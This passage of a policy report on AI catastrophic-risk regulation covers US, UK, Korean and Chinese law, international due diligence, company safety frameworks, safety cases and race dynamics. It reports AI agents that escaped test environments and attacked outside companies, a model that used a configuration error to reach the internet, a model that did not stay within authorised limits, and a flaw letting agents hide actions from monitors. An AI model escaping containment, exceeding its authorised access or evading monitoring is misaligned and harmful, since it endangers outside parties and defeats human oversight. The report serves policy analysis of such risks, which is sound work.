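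The rules on reporting incidents have large gaps. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably would not have counted. Most of the categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, and only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Research that Schwab and colleagues cite found other gaps. Developers don't have to report near misses, related incidents that are individually too small to report can't be counted together, and officials can't escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible. Leaving out near misses is a serious weakness in a law meant to generate evidence, because they provide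 much of the available evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version doesn't contain that ban, so the law now focuses mostly on disclosure rather than prevention.

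### Who checks the developer?

Illinois also modeled its SB 315 on SB 53, but SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to Halden's records could confirm that H3 took over 17 of the 100 networks and that the improved filter let through two of 500 attacks. This would catch a developer that misreports its results or skips a test, but not necessarily one with a bad threshold. Auditors compare what a company does with a standard, and if the standard is the company's own framework, a threshold of 40 networks passes as easily as one of 20.

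Two Californian bills deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require them to enrol with a state agency, which would also receive complaints about their conduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in civil lawsuits. That protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the state's willingness to withdraw designations.

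The US federal government has settled for a promise from AI companies. In September 2026 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could still help, because a board committee that receives an auditor's warning can't easily claim ignorance later, even though a court couldn't punish the company under the accord for ignoring the warning.

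### The duty of care that California rejected

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to withhold the model if that risk remained. The bill also required annual audits by outsiders.

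Developers don't set the standard of reasonable care themselves. Suppose Halden's framework allowed it to release H3 without a filter, and criminals then used H3 to shut down a region's hospitals. Under SB 53, Halden could answer that it had followed its framework. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a careful developer would have released the model without a filter. The attorney general could also have acted before anyone was hurt if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

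The bill was openly precautionary. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the state senate's analysis, which described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about machines going out of control, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that the penalties would make it too risky to do AI business in the state. Newsom objected instead that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

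Some of what the Chamber of Progress dismissed has since happened on a small scale. In 2026, models got out of test environments and attacked outside companies. These incidents weaken the claim that loss of control is fiction, though they don't prove that the bill's supporters were right about mass casualties, since nobody has died in such an attack. Newsom's objection to regulating models by size has held up better, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same computing threshold. Size is easier to accept as the basis for SB 53, which mainly requires paperwork, than for a law that can block a release.

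### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption. An attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the duties these laws impose stay in place unless the task force wins or Congress acts. In November 2026, California was still implementing SB 53, and Ziosi described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

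Companies want pre-emption for different reasons. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. A federal law of that kind would be stricter than SB 53. But a federal law that overrode the state laws without setting rules of its own would remove most of the binding duties that American developers have on catastrophic risk. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His view makes the stricter law less likely, at least for now. The same article puts the budget of the federal centre that tests AI at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

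### The British proposal

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has over 100 technical specialists and tests many of the most advanced models before release, but only because developers agree to it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards, several of which exist because the Institute relies on developers' cooperation. Developers don't have to give the Institute access, report incidents to it or delay a release when its assessment of a model is worse than their own.

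The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the main elements:

- A new regulator, separate from the Institute, could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.
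- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and to reassess a system whenever its capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially.
- Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, using technical evidence from the Institute.

Under this scheme, every developer would have to meet the same threshold, so Halden and its competitor couldn't set theirs at 20 and 40 networks for the same danger. Ministers wouldn't know the right number any better than the companies do, but voters could hold them responsible for it.

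The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers have had a comparable duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. They must protect people as far as is "reasonably practicable", and an employer on trial has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. A similar AI duty would cover dangers that no regulation mentioned, such as a filter that fails in a language Halden never tested, so lawmakers wouldn't need to amend the law for each new danger. But developers would find it harder to know in advance how much they had to do.

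Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for legislation in September. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* reports that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The committee favours lighter duties for low-risk systems. Some politicians want much stricter controls. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest in a series of private members' bills to curb or control AI development. TechRadar reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a ban.

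### What the British government says it will do

The government hasn't accepted the committee's proposal or ruled it out. In a September letter to the committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said the government would legislate wherever necessary but wouldn't rely on law alone. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills.

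So far the UK government has put more effort into cyber defence than into duties for developers. In a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. He also said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could help organisations identify and report near misses. Better cyber defences protect a hospital whichever country the attacking model comes from, and they don't require anyone to estimate the probability of an attack. But they do little against a biological weapon or a model that manipulates its users.

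On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. In a letter to him, the AI Security Institute warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said it remained "highly uncertain" about this (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham was using precautionary reasoning, because he called for action on a danger that his own experts hadn't established. He had firmer evidence on cyberattacks, since the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

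Burnham's response, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents it, consists mainly of requests and diplomacy. He proposed four international "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on them, and Burnham asked the companies to be transparent in the meantime. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, but he didn't announce a bill on frontier models. Requests for openness are weakest when a company withholds information, and Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out to him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

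### Objections to the British proposal

The most practical objection is that Britain doesn't control most of the developers. The committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China build the majority of the most advanced models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but an order to pause training in California would have no force, and anyone could still download an open Chinese model. The power would still be of some use, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and most developers want British customers. The committee wants it to cover both training and releases, but it would be much stronger over releases.

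Several regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that their biggest problem was a lack of resources rather than a lack of statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. This is a good argument against creating new duties without increasing regulators' budgets. It is less relevant to frontier models, because the Joint Committee found that no regulator has the power to block their release, and more staff would not change that.

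Companies worry about conflicting rules. At a hearing in February, before the business committee made its proposal, executives from Microsoft and Meta praised Britain's existing approach and asked for more alignment between countries. TechRadar suggests that expensive independent testing could strengthen the companies rich enough to pay for it. The committee would presumably reply that the duties apply only to designated high-risk systems, which small firms rarely build from scratch.

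Government inaction also burdens businesses. A speaker in a Lords debate that Westminster Brief reproduces complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled, so companies had to prepare for potentially heavy measures without knowing what they would be.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act already imposes a binding duty to reduce risk. An operator whose system exceeds the computing threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties are similar to those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but the fines are much smaller. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose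 fines. The ministry can also order an operator to stop or correct a violation, which a large developer would take more seriously than the fine.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, officials can keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting its registration. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter.

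China has common numerical acceptance criteria, which the EU's Code of Practice lacks. Under requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything. This shows that a government can set common limits, including on excessive caution. But the criteria mostly concern a chatbot's answers, including those about politics, and counting forbidden answers is much easier than measuring whether a model could help design a virus. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in 2025, does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance. China's 2023 rules also exempt research and development that doesn't offer a service to the public in China, so they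 leave much the same gap for internal models as the EU's exclusion might.

### Do strict rules in one place protect people elsewhere?

Most governments have done less than South Korea. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover how people use a system as what the system can do. A prohibition on use usually takes effect only after somebody has misused a model, which is too late for a precautionary measure.

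The survey describes a disagreement over whether these governments can rely on the EU instead. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more paperwork, so European rules protect only Europeans. Others argue that the Code of Practice requires changes to the model itself, and that nobody wants to train a different model for each market. Each view seems right about some duties. If the EU makes Halden train H3 to refuse requests for attacks, Brazilians get the same H3, but Brazil's government may never see a report that the EU makes Halden write. Meta's executive said at the British hearing that Meta doesn't build separate models for different countries, which fits this account. Safeguards outside the model, such as a filter or a waiting list for dangerous functions, are easier to switch off abroad.

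Anton Leicht thinks governments of countries without a frontier AI developer should focus on how people use AI within their borders, because they can't control its development. This is good advice for many harms, but it does little to protect a country from a virus or computer worm released elsewhere. Some lawyers have therefore asked whether states that host developers have any duties to other countries.

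### Do states have to act before there is proof?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that they do. Its argument has roughly four steps:

1. States have accepted the precautionary principle in treaties on climate, chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. It is therefore a general principle of international law and isn't confined to the environment.
2. AI might cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether this threat is real, but the harm would be irreversible, so waiting for proof could mean waiting too long.
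3. Human rights law obliges states to protect life, including from private companies, and the precautionary principle tells them how to do so when a threat is uncertain.
4. States must therefore regulate AI developers. They aren't merely allowed to.

The argument is meant to address a race in which no country or company wants to slow down alone. A legal obligation on all states would give each a reason to expect restraint from the others, though it wouldn't guarantee that restraint.

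Lawyers dispute whether precaution is a general principle of international law. Treaties bind only the states that join them, whereas customary law, which arises when states follow a practice and regard it as legally required, binds nearly all states. If precaution is customary, a government can't escape it by refusing to sign a treaty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* gives the evidence on both sides. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed "a trend" towards making precaution customary, which stops short of saying that it already is. A World Trade Organization panel had noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as customary, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that its reach in general international law was restricted to the environment. If so, it wouldn't automatically apply to AI.

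The step about extinction has a separate weakness, because states are much less likely to have agreed, even implicitly, to act against a threat whose existence scientists dispute than against one that scientists accept as possible. The argument would be easier to defend for large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

### Due diligence and the right to life

States may have an obligation whether or not precaution is part of customary law. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, confirmed that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment. This duty of due diligence requires a state to make the efforts that can reasonably be expected of it, given the science, its resources and the seriousness of the danger. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent".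 A state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions, but it isn't responsible merely because damage occurs.

The Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting such duties and didn't declare it a separate customary rule. The seabed chamber had gone a little further in 2011, when it called precaution an integral part of due diligence. Under this approach, a government that ignores a plausible warning may be negligent even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

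Applying the climate opinion to AI requires some caution because the opinion isn't binding, it concerns the environment, and the Court could rely on an overwhelming scientific consensus. It was also mostly about prevention, as this report uses the term. International law has a broader rule, from the Court's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, that a state must not knowingly allow people to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. If AI agents in one country repeatedly broke into foreign hospitals, and that country's government knew and did nothing, lawyers could make a respectable case under this rule without mentioning extinction or precaution. The rule would be much harder to use before the first attack, because it covers only what a state knowingly allows.

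The right to life is more useful at that earlier stage. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2018 that governments must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats to life" from private persons and companies. A threat can be foreseeable without being probable, so this duty partly supports the argument from precaution. The Committee added that the measures must not impose disproportionate burdens, which leaves governments a wide choice between, say, a reporting law and a ban. The Covenant's reach is also limited for the two countries where companies build most of the leading models. The United States is a party but has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory, and China has signed it without ratifying it.

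The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is more specific about technology but hardly more demanding. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes it as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but criticizes it for not specifically addressing existential risk. Governments that join must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each government chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies that aren't acting on a government's behalf, or to address the risks from those companies in some other way. The convention largely exempts research and development, and no country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia helped negotiate it, according to Schwab and colleagues.

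International law therefore supports a modest obligation better than the sweeping one in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. A government can hardly show due diligence towards frontier AI if it doesn't know what companies on its territory are testing and can't respond to a serious warning. Rules on disclosure and incidents would be a plausible minimum, and a ban would need much stronger evidence. International law also attributes the acts of states and provinces to their country, so SB 53 would count towards American diligence. Congress would weaken the American position if it pre-empted the state laws without replacing them.

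## How do AI companies act on a risk they cannot rule out?

The largest AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Such a framework specifies a capability threshold (something dangerous that a model might be able to do), a test of whether the model can do it, and the safeguards that the company must have in place if it can. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these promises "if-then commitments". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that three early policies also contained conditions for halting development if the safeguards weren't good enough.

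OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

This is difficult when a test is inconclusive. For biological weapons, testers can give the model only harmless substitute tasks, and must then judge what the scores mean. Under a precautionary rule, the company adds the safeguards even after an unclear result, unless it can rule out that the model is over the threshold. This goes further than the safety margin in the Code of Practice. Halden knew that H3 had scored 17 and that the threshold was 20, but a company with a biology score may not know which score would be dangerous.

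### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to take this step. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025, the company had released all its models under ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

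Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company couldn't determine whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested, but nobody had established that it would significantly help a would-be attacker. Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 protections when it released the model. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved only modestly and didn't come near the threshold.

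The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and only a megabyte could leave each second, stealing them would take more than eleven days, giving the security team time to notice.

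The safeguards had modest drawbacks. The classifiers needed some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, though Anthropic could exempt vetted users. It could also remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had a choice about applying ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the step as something the company's policy allowed, but also describes the higher standard as required whenever the company hasn't determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic hadn't determined this for Opus 4, so on that wording the safeguards were compulsory.

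### OpenAI treats models as "High"

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a browser and other tools. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, as its models approached the High threshold, the company had begun strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and consulting outside experts. Like Anthropic's classifiers, such safeguards can block a legitimate biologist's question because it looks like an attacker's.

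In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it was planning, as a precaution, as though each new model could reach the level it calls High in cyber. Such a model could develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws that nobody else knows about, or meaningfully help with a stealthy break-in at a company. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, again as a precaution. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which is made for programming. OpenAI trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, filtered what got past the refusals and looked for misuse afterwards. These measures also hinder security staff, who need much of the same help for defence.

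### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Under one version of that threshold, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The evidence was expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI immediately paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

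By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical. In the report's terms, the safeguards that had been precautionary in August were now mostly preventive, and adopting them as a precaution had given the company a 25-day head start.

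OpenAI has disclosed some of the drawbacks of its precautions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. The company also admitted "great cost and delays" to its research. Users had to accept that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

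OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, but its figures give some reason to doubt this. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. The other filters have to catch the 85 in every 1,000 attempts that still succeed.

### Promises that companies withdrew

Adding a filter to a model before releasing it is a fairly easy precaution. A safety framework matters more when the safeguards aren't ready and the company would have to stop. In 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*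 (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the dangerous model still gets built, and the careful developer has less influence over how. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals. The condition also means the pledge doesn't apply in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a lead it considers significant.

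Other companies have given themselves similar escape clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure, but it does so in a picture caption, which is weak evidence for a broad claim.

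Karnofsky defends the frameworks as early drafts. He argues that rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments now and revise them as they find problems. This is a good reason to tolerate changes that follow new evidence about a danger, but not to relax a safeguard because a rival has caught up, since that doesn't make the model any safer.

### The pauses of 2026 and what followed

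OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice within three months. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successes.) It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

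During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then closed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

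OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still cited Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. By then, OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. On 16 November, it had announced that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin assessments inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

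These decisions were expensive and the law probably didn't require them, so the frameworks aren't empty. But the decisions aren't strong evidence of precaution, because OpenAI paused after an attack and an escape, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests. Anthropic's later delay is a better example. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

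### Safety cases

Thresholds still have a weakness, because the company continues by default until a test gives it a reason to stop. A safety case changes that default. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

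Suppose Halden wants to train H4 for another month. Its safety case starts with a claim, "this run will not harm anyone outside the company", and divides it into smaller claims that staff can check:

- H4 can't reach the internet from its test environment.
- If H4 does get out, the monitors will notice.
- Staff will stop the run before H4 does any damage.

Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. Suppose tests suggest that containment fails in one run in 100 and that the monitors miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, H4 escapes unnoticed in one run in 2,000. But if the same flaw lets H4 out and hides the escape from the monitors, the figure could be as high as one in 100. This is a realistic worry because METR and Redwood found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A good reviewer would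 therefore spend more time checking whether the failures are independent than checking the two failure rates.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior leaders would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run would also cover its safety. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because engineers can't predict how models will behave at each new level of capability as well as they can predict how a reactor will behave.

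This amounts to a voluntary reversal of the burden of proof, because the run stops if the evidence about H4 is inconclusive. But as under the Code, the company that writes the argument also decides whether it is convincing. A veto helps if the person who holds it can use it without damaging their career. Outside assessors help more if they see the argument before the run and can publish their disagreement.

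### Can one company afford to be careful?

A company with good safety cases still faces competition. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100, and each can either wait to improve its safeguards or rush. A developer that rushes alone takes market share worth 25 from its rival. Each developer that rushes also adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company 400, which adds an expected loss of 20 for each. The table shows the first developer's result.

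| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 5 |
| Rush | 55 | 10 |

A developer gets 5 more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 10 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited. This conclusion depends on how much a developer gains by rushing. If rushing won it only 15 of the market, waiting would be better even for a developer whose rival rushed. A company can therefore delay briefly, or for longer if it is far ahead, but may need an agreement or a law to delay any further.

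Amodei asked for such coordination in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would give researchers time to make them safer. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and international coordination, including with China.

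Competitors responded more warmly than one might expect. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the plan, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but said that a handful of entities must not control AI. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering". Agreeing to admit evaluators is much easier than agreeing to train more slowly.

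The sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is more specific. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a successor, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much precaution the company thinks it can take alone.

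The six-week delay is also small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

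The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which points this out, raises the better objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to continue. The delay was probably real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to wait needs to know that Anthropic is waiting too. White also reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, which is unlikely to have increased confidence in the company.

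OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as the sequel. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability limits. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures, and the company left open who would enforce the limits.

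Some critics think that slowing down doesn't address the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If it can't, a few extra weeks of it won't help much. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

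### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

If rivals agreed to wait, they might break competition law. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or technical development. An agreement is exempt if the companies can prove that it brings progress from which consumers also benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

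Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. Suppose Halden and its competitor agree to cut their test computers off from the internet. They still compete on everything else, so the agreement is probably lawful. If they agree not to train a model larger than H3 for a year, they restrict technical development, and customers lose a better product. It would be worse if they also set conditions that a new company couldn't meet. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common standards may be possible as long as they don't stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

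American companies face a similar problem at home. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. In 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, then pointed out that antitrust law might prevent it.

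Agreements between companies to develop more slowly are rightly suspect under competition law, because they save the companies money and could disguise a cartel as a safety measure. A statutory waiting period avoids most of this difficulty, because a developer that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its rivals, and the legislature rather than the market leaders chooses the length. It would also bind companies that had refused to join an agreement. Amodei's proposed law is therefore a sounder route to a long delay than a pact between companies, but Congress would have to pass it, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

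## Can duties cover effects that nobody foresaw?

A waiting period before release gives a developer more time to test for the dangers it has thought of. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of, and most statutes on AI risk cover only risks that somebody could foresee. This limit makes sense, since a regulator can't order a company to prevent an event that neither of them can describe. But a law can require procedures that limit damage whatever its cause, just as building codes require fire doors, which slow the spread of a fire however it started.

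### How the statutes use "foreseeable"

| Provision | What it defines or requires | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Systemic risk | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or interaction with other systems |
| AI Act, Article 9(2) | Risk management for high-risk systems, such as hiring software | "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" |
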